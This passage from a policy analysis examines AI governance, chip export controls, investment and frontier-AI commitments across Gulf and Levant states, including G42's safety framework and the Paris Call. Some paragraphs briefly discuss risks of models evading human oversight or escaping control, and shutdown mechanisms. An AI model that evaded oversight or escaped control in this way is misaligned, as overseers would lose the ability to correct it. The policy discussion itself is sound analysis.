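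Critics argue that a country in crisis should restore electricity first. L'Orient Today reported that the Cabinet session that approved the AI ministry also heard from the energy minister, who wanted short-term aid from Qatar to follow support from Kuwait. For a small AI project, power cuts are a bigger obstacle than the cost of power, because a server needs batteries and a private generator to keep working through them. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so running it constantly for a year would cost roughly $24,000 at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, the main rate that Lebanon's state utility introduced in 2022.

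Finance is at least as serious a problem. Lebanon's banks have restricted withdrawals since the financial crisis began in 2019, and the state defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020. A start-up can't count on a bank loan for computing equipment, and the state has little money for subsidies.

Shehadi told engineering students at the American University of Beirut that Lebanon can compete "because of its minds", according to Saydi. This is a reasonable strategy for software, since a programmer in Beirut can rent computing power abroad. But it makes Lebanon dependent on foreign providers' terms, and it will work only if its engineers stay. The critics seem right that a new ministry is not urgent, though their electricity argument is weaker than it looks, because a ministry would cost very little compared with a power station. The better objection is that Lebanon needs one body with a budget and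 clear powers, and the current proposals could divide the work among several.

### Syria after sanctions

In Syria, sanctions mattered more than any AI policy. A US order of August 2011 banned American companies from supplying most services to the country, so a shop in Damascus could not ordinarily open an account with an American cloud provider. Export controls covered nearly all American goods except food and medicine. Non-US companies often refused Syrian customers too, because they feared American penalties.

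Governments removed most of these barriers after the Assad government fell in December 2024:

- The US Treasury authorised most transactions with Syria in May 2025, and President Trump ended the main sanctions programme from 1 July.
- The EU lifted its economic sanctions in May 2025 but kept restrictions on arms and on technology that could serve internal repression.
- In September 2025 BIS let exporters send most ordinary goods without a licence and promised to look favourably on applications for civilian telecoms and power equipment.
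- Congress repealed the Caesar Act, which had threatened foreign investors with sanctions, in December 2025.

These changes helped cloud users far more than buyers of chips. A Syrian university, for example, could more easily rent an H100 in Frankfurt than import one. An American company can now legally rent computing to most Syrian businesses, although it must still check for people and groups under sanctions and may decide that the market is too small to be worth the trouble. Advanced AI chips still required a licence under the BIS rule, and at the end of 2025 Syria was still on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

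The remaining EU sanctions could limit some uses of AI in Syria even if Syria adopts no part of the AI Act. For example, they might prevent a European supplier from selling the interior ministry software to monitor internet traffic or identify protesters. This limit is weak because the ministry could turn to a Chinese supplier or adapt an open-weight model itself.

Gulf companies have been among the most prominent investors in Syria. In May 2025 a consortium led by Qatar's UCC Holding signed a $7 billion deal for power stations, and in February 2026 the Saudi telecoms company STC agreed to invest about $800 million in a fibre-optic network of some 4,500 kilometres. Syria needs both the power and the network before it can run large data centres. The contracts may shape its technology more than a national AI strategy would, since whoever builds the network usually helps choose the equipment.

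### The Palestinian territories

The Palestinian Authority has a national AI strategy but does not control much of the infrastructure the strategy depends on. The 1995 interim agreement with Israel recognised a Palestinian right to build a separate telecoms system, but Israel controls the allocation of radio frequencies and the entry of equipment, and it restricts goods that could have a military use. It allowed Palestinian operators to launch 3G mobile service in the West Bank only in January 2018, several years after its own operators had introduced 4G. Gaza still had only 2G when the war began in October 2023, and the war destroyed much of its telecoms network.

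These limits affect what the Authority can regulate. It could require hospitals in Nablus to keep patients' scans on local servers, as Kuwait's data rules might do for Kuwaiti hospitals, but the hospitals would need Israeli permission to import the servers. If they used a foreign cloud service instead, the scans would generally travel through Israeli networks, and the Authority would have little power over the provider.

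The Authority also depends on Israel and foreign donors for money. Israel collects the import duties and other taxes that make up most of the Authority's revenue, and it has repeatedly withheld part of them. Donors cover some of the shortfall. A Palestinian ministry that wants an AI service therefore needs a donor to pay for it and Israel to admit the hardware, whether or not the Authority copies the EU AI Act.

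### A fourth source of models?

Gulf states already supply much of the infrastructure in these places. Companies from Kuwait and Bahrain own two of Jordan's three mobile operators, Zain and Umniah, and Qatar's Ooredoo is the largest shareholder in one of the two Palestinian operators. The UAE has also exported training by backing One Million Jordanian Coders, a programme launched in 2019 and modelled on an earlier Emirati scheme.

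There is less evidence that the Gulf supplies legal text. The strongest evidence is Jordan's data protection law, whose right to object closely matches Qatar's. Jordan's AI code and strategy credit UNESCO and Jordanian policy, and the strategy's foreign partners were the EU and UN agencies. The Gulf states also have little binding AI law to offer, since most of their AI texts are voluntary.

Arabic models may spread further than laws. G42's Jais family includes an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop graphics card. A Lebanese school could run it during a power cut with a modest battery. As with humain-m3, the model's answers might reflect its developers' choices, in which case the school would be importing some Emirati standards along with the software.

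For larger AI models, these states will probably have to rent computing power, some of which may come from the Gulf. A Jordanian company that rented American chips from G42 would have to pass G42's customer screening, so the Gulf would be passing on American access conditions more than offering a governance model of its own.

Bahrain's data embassy law would let a Lebanese ministry keep backup records in Bahrain under Lebanese law, away from Beirut's power cuts. However, the wartime attacks on Bahrain's data centres make it a risky place for the only backup.

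## Trade, investment, chips and security compared

None of these states has adopted a single foreign governance model in full. Saudi Arabia, for example, has drafted European-style risk tiers for AI systems that will run largely on American chips, and some of the AI models on those chips will be Chinese. The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | Source of legal text | Source of access conditions | Main technology suppliers | Binding force |
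|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection laws | EU and French law; neighbours' versions of it | None | Not specific to any supplier | Binding on companies, much less on the state |
| Saudi Responsible AI Policy | EU risk tiers; approval procedure of unclear origin | None | American and Chinese | Draft |
| Saudi law on foreign data centres | Estonia's data embassy; perhaps Bahrain's law | Treaties with guest countries | Mainly American cloud companies | Draft |
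| UAE policy on AI | OECD and UNESCO principles; older Emirati speech laws | None | American companies; Abu Dhabi's own models | Charter voluntary; decree-law binds federal bodies |
| G42 | US security standards | US government and Microsoft | American | US export law and contracts |
| HUMAIN and Saudi technology purchases | No Chinese legal text found | US Commerce Department, on unpublished terms | American chips; Chinese networks, cloud services and models | US export law |
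| Pax Silica | Joint texts led by the US | None in the texts | Mostly American | Political statements |
| Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman | UNESCO and GCC texts; UAE data law in Oman | US licences, through cloud companies | Mostly American cloud companies | AI policies voluntary; Oman's right to human review binding |
| Jordan, Lebanon, Syria and the Palestinian territories | UNESCO principles; French and Gulf data laws | Donors, US licences and Israeli import controls | Various foreign companies | AI policies voluntary |

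Legal text comes mostly from Europe and international organisations, while access conditions come mostly from the United States, so the same explanation may not fit both.

### Trade with China, Europe and the United States

If trade determined which model of AI governance states chose, they would follow the rules of their biggest trading partners. The next table gives rough estimates of partners' shares of each state's goods trade in 2024, to the nearest 5%. Each estimate divides the trade recorded in a partner's customs figures by the state's total trade. The UAE's shares are the least certain because it re-exports much of what it imports.

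| | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| UAE | 10% | 5% | Under 5% |
| Qatar | 20% | 10% | Under 5% |
| Kuwait | 20% | 10% | Under 5% |
| Oman | 35% | 5% | Under 5% |
| Bahrain | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Jordan | 10–15% | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| Lebanon | 10% | 25% | Under 5% |

The table leaves out Syria, whose figures are unreliable, and the Palestinian territories, which trade mostly with Israel.

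These trade shares are poor predictors of a state's AI rules. Oman does about a third of its trade with China, mainly by selling it oil, yet its most important AI rule is derived from European data protection law. Saudi Arabia trades about four times as much with China as with the United States, but it has accepted American conditions on chips and apparently copied no Chinese AI law. Lebanon fits the trade pattern best, since the EU is its largest partner and its data protection law is largely French in approach. But France governed Lebanon until 1943 and Lebanese lawyers have drawn on French law ever since, so this history alone may explain the law's approach.

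The chip exemption of July 2026 did not depend on having a free trade agreement with the United States. Jordan, Bahrain and Oman have such agreements, but only the UAE, which has none, got the exemption.

Goods trade probably matters so little because most of it involves no personal data. A Chinese refiner that buys Omani crude has no reason to care how Omani banks score borrowers, but a German bank that sends customer files to Dubai has to check how the recipient will protect them. Trade in financial and digital services therefore explains the Dubai free zone's European-style law much better than the UAE's total trade does.

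### Who gains influence from Gulf money

The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. That is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's GDP in 2024. The total is so large that it probably includes borrowed money and projects that investors had already planned.

Gulf funds have also bought into AI companies directly:

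- **American firms:** Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and is a founding investor in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026.
- **French firms:** MGX is building an AI campus near Paris with the model developer Mistral, the French state investment bank and Nvidia. In February 2025 the UAE and France put the cost of a 1-gigawatt campus at €30 billion to €50 billion.
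- **Chinese firms:** Aramco's venture fund backed Zhipu. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in MiniMax when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, eight months before MiniMax's Arabic model for HUMAIN came out. G42 said in 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings, but Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, reportedly took over the fund that had held them.

The pledges may have helped the Gulf states get chips. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to $1 trillion the day before the Commerce Department approved HUMAIN's purchases. But the size of a pledge does not predict the number of chips. HUMAIN and the UAE's G42 got the same allowance, although the UAE had promised $400 billion more. In May 2025, Qatar and the White House announced an "economic exchange" worth $1.2 trillion, but no comparable approval for a Qatari company has become public. Qatar may have asked for fewer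 chips, since it founded its state AI company only that December.

Influence depends more on the terms of an investment than on its size. Microsoft put $1.5 billion into G42, about a thousandth of the UAE's pledge, and received a board seat and the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. No Gulf fund is known to have comparable rights over a leading American AI developer.

Gulf investors can still gain influence from the prospect that they will invest more. In 2024 Anthropic reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy its shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, although an Abu Dhabi fund bought some. A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo published by Wired that the company would seek Gulf investment. He acknowledged that the implicit promise of more money in later rounds could give investors some soft power. This is a real concern for a company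 that needs tens of billions of dollars, but it is about Gulf influence over American developers, and there is little sign that the investments have changed AI law in the Gulf. The UAE has adopted neither the EU AI Act nor Chinese rules, although it is building in France and owns shares in Chinese companies.

### Did laws change after licence decisions?

If access to chips drove AI law, new rules should appear soon after Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. It has made four major decisions on them since 2023.

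| American decision | What followed within about six months |
|---|---|
| October 2023: licence requirement extended to the Gulf | G42 dropped its Chinese partners |
| May 2025: AI Diffusion Rule abandoned | Bahrain's national AI policy; Saudi data-centre law still a draft |
| November 2025: G42 and HUMAIN approved | Saudi Arabia's draft Responsible AI Policy |
| July 2026: exemption for approved UAE buyers | Oman's data protection amendments; the UAE's decree-law on federal bodies |

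Some new text followed almost every decision, but this could be chance. The six-month periods after the four decisions cover about 23 of the 38 months from October 2023 to early December 2026, so a law issued on a random date in that time would have had a 60% chance of falling into one of them.

The content of the texts doesn't suggest a link either. Bahrain's policy, Oman's right to human review and the UAE's rules for federal bodies do nothing to keep chips away from China. The Saudi draft would make companies get approval for high-risk AI, which American suppliers are unlikely to have requested. The strongest case for a link is Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign data centres, which the government may have written partly with Washington in mind but apparently has not enacted.

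Chip access mostly changed what companies do. G42 replaced its Huawei equipment, screened its staff and customers, and promised to track its chips. Washington did not need an Emirati statute on any of this because it could refuse the next export licence. Chips are therefore the best explanation for the access conditions, but they explain the published laws poorly.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against several Arab states. By the UAE's count, its defences had destroyed 2,265 drones and 551 ballistic missiles by 10 May. A ceasefire has been in place since 8 April.

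On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and cut power to its equipment (Fortune, 2026). A third centre, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon attributed this to a drone that landed nearby, while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes it to debris. Banking, payment and food-delivery services failed in parts of the region.

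Cloud companies spread their customers' data over several sites so that a fire or power cut at one does not stop the service. This protects much less well against an enemy who can attack two sites in one morning. The obvious remedy is to keep a copy in another country, but a bank required to keep its customers' data in the UAE can't simply restart its service in Frankfurt. The war therefore gave Gulf governments a reason to loosen their storage rules or sign data embassy agreements. Saudi Arabia's October 2026 consultation on its data storage rules may reflect this, although the announcement did not link it to the war.

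Analysts disagree about the effect on investment. RUSI, a British defence think tank, said the strikes had created global uncertainty about the resilience and security of digital infrastructure. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued that Iran had meant to create hesitation about the UAE's plans and had failed. Later events mostly support him. G42 received its first large shipment of chips by May, Amazon kept to its plan for a Saudi cloud region, and HUMAIN announced new capacity in October. But companies had planned much of this before the war, and a decision to build a data centre in Spain instead of Abu Dhabi, for example, might never become public.

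The war had a clearer effect on American export policy. When BIS gave the UAE its new status in July, it cited the country's support for US security interests, including in the war. But the war can only have added to earlier reasons, since the two governments had already agreed on the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025.

Defence ties alone do not give a state easier access to chips. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet. Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region and received a written US security guarantee in October 2025. Kuwait and Jordan also host American forces. Iran attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait as well, but none of these states got the UAE's exemption. Saudi Arabia did not get it either, although its air force reportedly struck Iranian launch sites in secret. The UAE combined military cooperation with a huge AI project, and BIS may have required both.

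Political alignment doesn't guarantee access to chips either. Singapore had helped found Pax Silica and signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. That same day, BIS released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, because of the risk that the chips would end up in China. According to Morrison Foerster, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore supply its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but generally not one in Saudi Arabia.

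### Control at home

Trade, investment, chips and security all concern relations with foreign powers, but rulers may also choose rules that leave their own power intact. If so, they would probably copy the duties that foreign rules place on companies and leave out the limits on the state.

The data protection laws fit this prediction closely, because they bind companies much more than the state. The Saudi draft AI policy, which lets SDAIA decide which systems are banned, and the UAE's mix of light rules for developers and heavy penalties for mocking officials fit it closely too.

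Other evidence fits less well with the view that these governments care only about control. The UAE's decree-law of December 2026 makes federal bodies review AI decisions and tell the people affected, though the Cabinet sets the controls itself. Saudi Arabia offered to let foreign courts control data in Riyadh, though the draft lets the government terminate the arrangement. Both governments therefore gave up less than it seems. Bahrain is harder to explain, because its government opposed a bill that would have given it licensing powers over AI. Its officials apparently worried more about vague drafting and duplicated rules.

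One could stretch this explanation to fit any outcome, since both a strict law and the absence of a law can be described as a form of control. An independent authority that could inspect the interior ministry's AI systems and order it to switch them off would count against the explanation, but none of the ten states and territories has one. Rulers' preferences aren't the only possible reason such authorities are missing, though. Lebanon's politics are much more competitive than the Gulf's, and it has no independent data protection authority either, probably because its government is weak and short of money.

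The desire to keep control at home explains what these states left out of the laws they borrowed, but not why Abu Dhabi accepted American monitoring of its chips despite wanting control over its own computing. Its need for chips explains that decision better.

### Two scholarly accounts

Albous and colleagues examined how far the six Gulf states' AI strategies from 2018 to 2024 align with international standards, particularly the EU's. They coded passages using a fixed list of themes, looked for connections between them and counted words. Professional translators translated the Arabic texts, and the researchers checked the translations by having them translated back into Arabic.

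The word count used TF-IDF, a measure meant to find terms distinctive of one document. It multiplies a word's share of a document by the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. If a 10,000-word strategy uses "privacy" 20 times and all six strategies contain the word, its score is 20/10,000 × 6/6, or 0.002. If "camels" appears five times in that strategy and in no other, it scores 5/10,000 × 6/1, or 0.003, and ranks higher. The measure can show what a government emphasises, but not whether its strategy is binding.

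Albous and colleagues interpreted their results using the Multiple Streams Framework, a theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and political will come together. In the Gulf, the problem was usually dependence on oil, and the political will came from rulers, through programmes such as Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030. This supports the fifth explanation, since it traces policy to rulers' own aims. They also treat a strong data protection law as a sign that a government wants to involve companies and civil society. That seems doubtful, because Saudi Arabia's law lets a borrower correct an error in their file but gives charities and universities no say in AI policy.

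The study's conclusion that the Gulf states rely on "soft regulation" was largely right at the time but now needs qualifying. Oman has created a right to human review of automated decisions, the UAE has set binding requirements for its federal bodies, and Saudi Arabia has drafted bans and an approval procedure. The study's reliance on national strategies was also a limitation from the start, because they do not include contracts such as G42's 2024 agreement with Microsoft.

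Other scholars treat the UAE and Saudi Arabia as "swing states", which cannot match the United States or China in chips and models but have enough money and energy that both powers want them as partners. This account comes from realism, the theory that states seek power and security because no higher authority protects them. These scholars map the state companies, funds and officials involved in AI, along with their foreign partners. On this view, the Gulf states align with Washington but keep other options open, and make themselves hard to replace by financing and hosting data centres.

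The account describes Saudi Arabia well, but it fits G42 less well now that the company has given up its Chinese suppliers. It also focuses on the two states with the largest AI projects, so it can't show whether money and energy are enough to make a state a major AI power. Kuwait has both and has not become a comparable power. The account also explains little about domestic law, since a state could shift between Washington and Beijing whether or not its laws include a right to human review.

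### The Nvidia crisis and a threatened tax

In November 2026 two shocks tested the Gulf's dependence on a single supplier. The first was at Nvidia, where Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of two affairs, one with a suspected Chinese spy, according to Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026). Huang had personal ties to Gulf leaders. The National's *Gulf business leaders rally behind Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that as the board considered his future, the Dubai developer Hussain Sajwani and the Saudi investor Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed said losing him would be a mistake.

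The immediate effects were small. Nvidia had reported no changes to its deals by 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026). The company set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but check more carefully how customers use the chips. The analyst Irina Tsukerman, however, warned that negotiations over data centres and chip access might slow.

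The Gulf states depend on Nvidia much more than it depends on them, so they could not easily use their orders to win better terms. If a GB300 costs about $50,000, G42's whole allowance of 35,000 chips is worth $1.75 billion. That is less than 2% of the $107.6 billion in revenue from Nvidia's data-centre business in the quarter that ended in October.

Gulf companies already deal with chip suppliers other than Nvidia. HUMAIN runs AMD chips, and G42 has worked with Cerebras. Both suppliers are American, so switching to them would still leave the buyers dependent on Washington. Buying chips made in Taiwan would not help either, because US export controls also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Huawei is the main non-American alternative, but it has too few advanced chips to replace Nvidia on the scale Gulf companies need.

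The second shock came on 20 November, when President Trump said that American companies building AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He said China would otherwise "take all of them". He gave no rate, date or legal basis, and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials. The only project he named was in Finland, according to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026).

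The threat contradicted his administration's policy. Five days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) had described the United States as committed to the "global adoption of American technology". The July rule had exempted eight American companies from chip licences in the UAE so that they could build there more easily.

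A tax could do more damage in the Gulf than Huang's departure. American companies are supposed to manage 80% of the computing power under the UAE's framework with Washington, and xAI plans a 500-megawatt data centre with HUMAIN. If the tax applied only to companies that build or own data centres, OpenAI might avoid it by renting space from G42. If it also covered renting, the Abu Dhabi campus could lose most of its intended users.

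The July rule encourages G42 to become an American company, but if it did, it might have to pay a tax on the data centres it builds at home.

Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggested that uncertainty over the threatened tax could give Gulf technology companies an edge. They could take customers from American cloud companies if those companies held back, but they would need American chips too, and Washington could refuse the licences. The tax was still only a threat by early December, but it showed that the Gulf states' main risk is that Washington will change its mind, which they can't avoid by finding another chip company.

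### What nine cases can establish

A few cases are enough to disprove simple claims. Neither joining Pax Silica nor hosting an American fleet, for example, guarantees a chip exemption.

Nine cases cannot show how much each cause contributed. The cases are not independent, since the UAE appears in several of them and the states copy one another. The causes also tend to occur together. The UAE is rich, plans the region's largest AI campus, has pledged the most investment and cooperates closely with the US military, so nobody can tell from its success which of these mattered most. Some of the most important evidence is secret, including HUMAIN's licence conditions. Every state here depends on American chips, so there is no comparable Gulf state without that dependence to measure them against.

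Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, which came under the American licence requirement in November 2026, would be useful comparisons because they differ widely in wealth, trade and military ties. If their companies start tracking chips and screening customers while their AI laws stay the same, that would strengthen the case that licences change companies' conduct more than legislation does. G42's deadline on 6 April 2027 will also show whether Washington insists on American ownership or accepts the monitoring that G42 has already promised.

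## What the choices mean for coordination on frontier AI

The chip deals are making the Gulf a place where companies can train frontier models. If governments ever agree to test such models before release, or to limit how companies train them, the agreement will have to cover data centres in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh as well as Texas. The Gulf states' private arrangements with Washington could make that easier or harder.

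### Summits, treaties and their signatories

Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined the international talks on frontier AI at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Both signed its declaration, as did the United States and China. *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape* (Soliman 2023) found that the declaration lacked specific policy goals but gave later talks a useful foundation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, both Gulf states signed a more specific ministerial statement, but China did not. The signatories named some severe dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons or that evade human oversight, and promised to work together on thresholds for them.

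Later summits paid more attention to growth and access. The UAE signed the statement of the February 2025 summit in Paris, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, as did China. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the endorsers, but none of the other Arab states and territories covered here. On security, the declaration endorses "industry-led voluntary measures".

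| Text or body | Known participants from the Gulf and the Levant | Duties about frontier models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Saudi Arabia, UAE | None | Political |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Saudi Arabia, UAE | Joint work on risk thresholds | Political |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Publish risk limits; stop work on a model that cannot stay within them | Voluntary |
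| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | None | General duties to manage AI's risks to rights | Treaty |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | UAE | None | Political |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Dialogue open to all UN members | None | Advisory |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Oman, Saudi Arabia, UAE | None | Political |
| OECD's Global Partnership on AI | Saudi Arabia | None | Policy forum |
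| UNESCO's AI ethics centre | Saudi Arabia, as host | None | Research and training |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Oman | None known | Treaty founding an organisation |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Bahrain | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Political |

Only the Seoul company commitments and the Paris Call set out specific measures for frontier developers, and neither is legally binding. The Council of Europe convention binds its parties, but it is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which may explain why the Gulf monarchies have not joined. It also lets parties exempt national security.

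Saudi Arabia has put more effort into institutions. *Saudi designates 2026 as Year of Artificial Intelligence* (Middle East AI News) reports that it joined the Global Partnership on AI, a policy forum hosted by the OECD, in early 2026. Riyadh also has an AI ethics centre under UNESCO's auspices. *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (Asharq Al-Awsat) reports that the Cabinet has approved the centre's statute, and that the centre's projects include an AI Olympiad, a programme for women in AI and a multilingual lexicon. In September 2026 Riyadh hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics, where SDAIA's president urged countries to work together (Hassan, 2026, *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*).

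These activities let the kingdom take part in debates on AI ethics, but they have little bearing on frontier models, since none of the listed projects tests a model for dangerous abilities. The UN's scientific panel is more relevant to them, but its 40 experts may only summarise the evidence for governments, not prescribe policy.

### Oman in China's organisation

Twenty-nine countries established China's World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026 by signing an agreement in Shanghai. It aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Ameerudheen's *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that an undersecretary from the ministry that runs Oman's AI policy signed for the country. Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data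 Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members, and Oman is the only one among the ten states and territories covered here.

The organisation's council takes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. Its priorities are to train people in developing countries, match suppliers of AI with users, and support the UN's work. It could help an Omani ministry find a cheap open-weight model and learn to run it. None of these priorities would require a developer to test a model or report an accident. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

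Oman's law shows no sign of this so far. Two months after the signing, the sultan gave people a right to human review of automated decisions, a right that comes from European law by way of the UAE. Membership has not visibly worsened Washington's treatment of Oman either, because Oman already needed American licences for advanced chips. Three other founding members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, came under the same licence requirement in November. But so did Singapore and Thailand, which are not members, so membership probably had little to do with the decision.

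### Bahrain and the Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the most detailed political text on frontier AI, and Bahrain is the only Arab state to sign it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the United States, China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE or any Gulf company.

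Developers that signed the Paris Call promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build ways to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". Governments promise to give whistleblowers safe channels, and recognise that laws are needed to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power. That seems right, since the text names no inspector, deadline or penalty.

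Bahrain has no frontier developer, so most of the call does not apply to it. The exception is the passage on responsibility for damage, because Bahrain's government has opposed the AI bill that would create a right to compensation. The government could follow that passage by showing how the civil code would handle an AI accident with thousands of victims, or by proposing a clearer rule of its own.

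The call may matter more in Abu Dhabi. The government there did not sign it, but OpenAI and Microsoft did, and OpenAI is a partner in the Stargate UAE data centre. OpenAI's promise to be able to shut down models within its control has no geographical limit, so it would cover a model OpenAI trained on G42's premises. G42 itself has made no such promise under the call.

### G42's safety framework

G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute were among the 16 companies that promised at Seoul to publish the limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, in time for the February 2025 summit in Paris. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

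G42 published its framework on time, but the institute apparently did not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies as of that December, and the institute is not one of them. The list also omits MiniMax, the Chinese company that developed HUMAIN's Arabic model and joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. HUMAIN, founded a year after Seoul, is not on the list either.

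As written, G42's framework compares well with those of much larger developers. METR looked for nine elements in developers' policies, and G42's is one of six that contain them all, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. G42's policy sets conditions for halting both the development and the release of a model, while Amazon's and xAI's set them only for release. METR recorded whether each element was present but did not grade it. METR and another safety group, SaferAI, also helped G42 write the framework.

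The framework works by matching protections to abilities. G42 tests a model throughout its life to see whether it has crossed a threshold. The biological threshold, as METR quotes it, is helping someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or making it easier to design far more damaging ones. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection on two scales, each with four levels, which G42 summarises on its website:

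- The deployment levels limit what users can do. Level 2 adds real-time monitoring and filters on prompts, and level 3 adds attacks by testers and a gradual release.
- The security levels protect the model's weights from theft. Level 1 is for models safe enough to release openly, while level 3 requires encryption and access controls involving several people.

G42 could therefore publish the weights of a small Arabic model such as Jais, but it would have to keep the weights secure for a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

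G42's thresholds cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not chemical weapons, AI that speeds up AI research, or AI that escapes human control. When G42 announced the framework, it said the thresholds also dealt with "autonomous decision-making risks", but its website lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that does AI research. A G42 model that could improve its successors without human help would not cross any of G42's current thresholds. This is probably the most serious gap for a company with so much new computing power.

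Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether G42 keeps its promises. An internal board oversees compliance. G42 promised annual external reviews and transparency reports, so the first should have been ready by about February 2026. But its web page on the framework offers only the framework. No Emirati law requires more. Publishing the reviews would take little effort and would make G42's commitments much more credible.

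### A model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold in Europe

Suppose G42 installs all 35,000 GB300 chips in its 2025 allowance, uses them together to train a chatbot and sells it to companies in Germany. G42's duties under the EU AI Act would depend on whether the training passes 10^25 operations, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so it matters how quickly G42 would reach that threshold.

Nvidia gives the speed of a rack of 72 GB300s as 360 quadrillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. That figure assumes a shortcut, skipping zeros in the data, that ordinary training rarely uses. Without it the speed halves to 180 quadrillion, or 2.5 quadrillion per chip. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the theoretical speed is a realistic rate for a large training run. The whole cluster would then perform

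35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second,

and would need

10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 286,000 seconds, or about 3.3 days.

Training at 8-bit precision, which developers increasingly use, could roughly halve the time. A tenth of the chips would need 33 days.

**European duties.** G42 would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold. If G42 began training as soon as it decided to, the training could finish before the notice was due. Before selling the model, G42 would have to appoint a representative in the EU and meet the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to such a model, including its source code, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever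 is higher.

No US federal law would require G42 to test the model. US export rules would matter if the model's real customer were a Chinese company, or if G42 wanted more chips after its approval ends in April 2027. A 33-day run on the full cluster would pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it is unclear how far it would apply to a company in Abu Dhabi.

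**Emirati duties.** The UAE has no rule on training frontier models. Its speech laws would matter only once someone published what the chatbot wrote.

| | Could it inspect the training? | Could it stop the training? |
|---|---|---|
| G42's management | Yes | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi's government | Yes, through its influence over G42 | Yes, by instruction |
| Microsoft | It can audit how G42 uses its technology | Only by withdrawing that technology |
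| US Commerce Department | It can check the chips, with Emirati cooperation | Not directly; it can cut off future chips and American support |
| European Commission | It can examine the model once G42 sells it in the EU | No; it can stop European sales |

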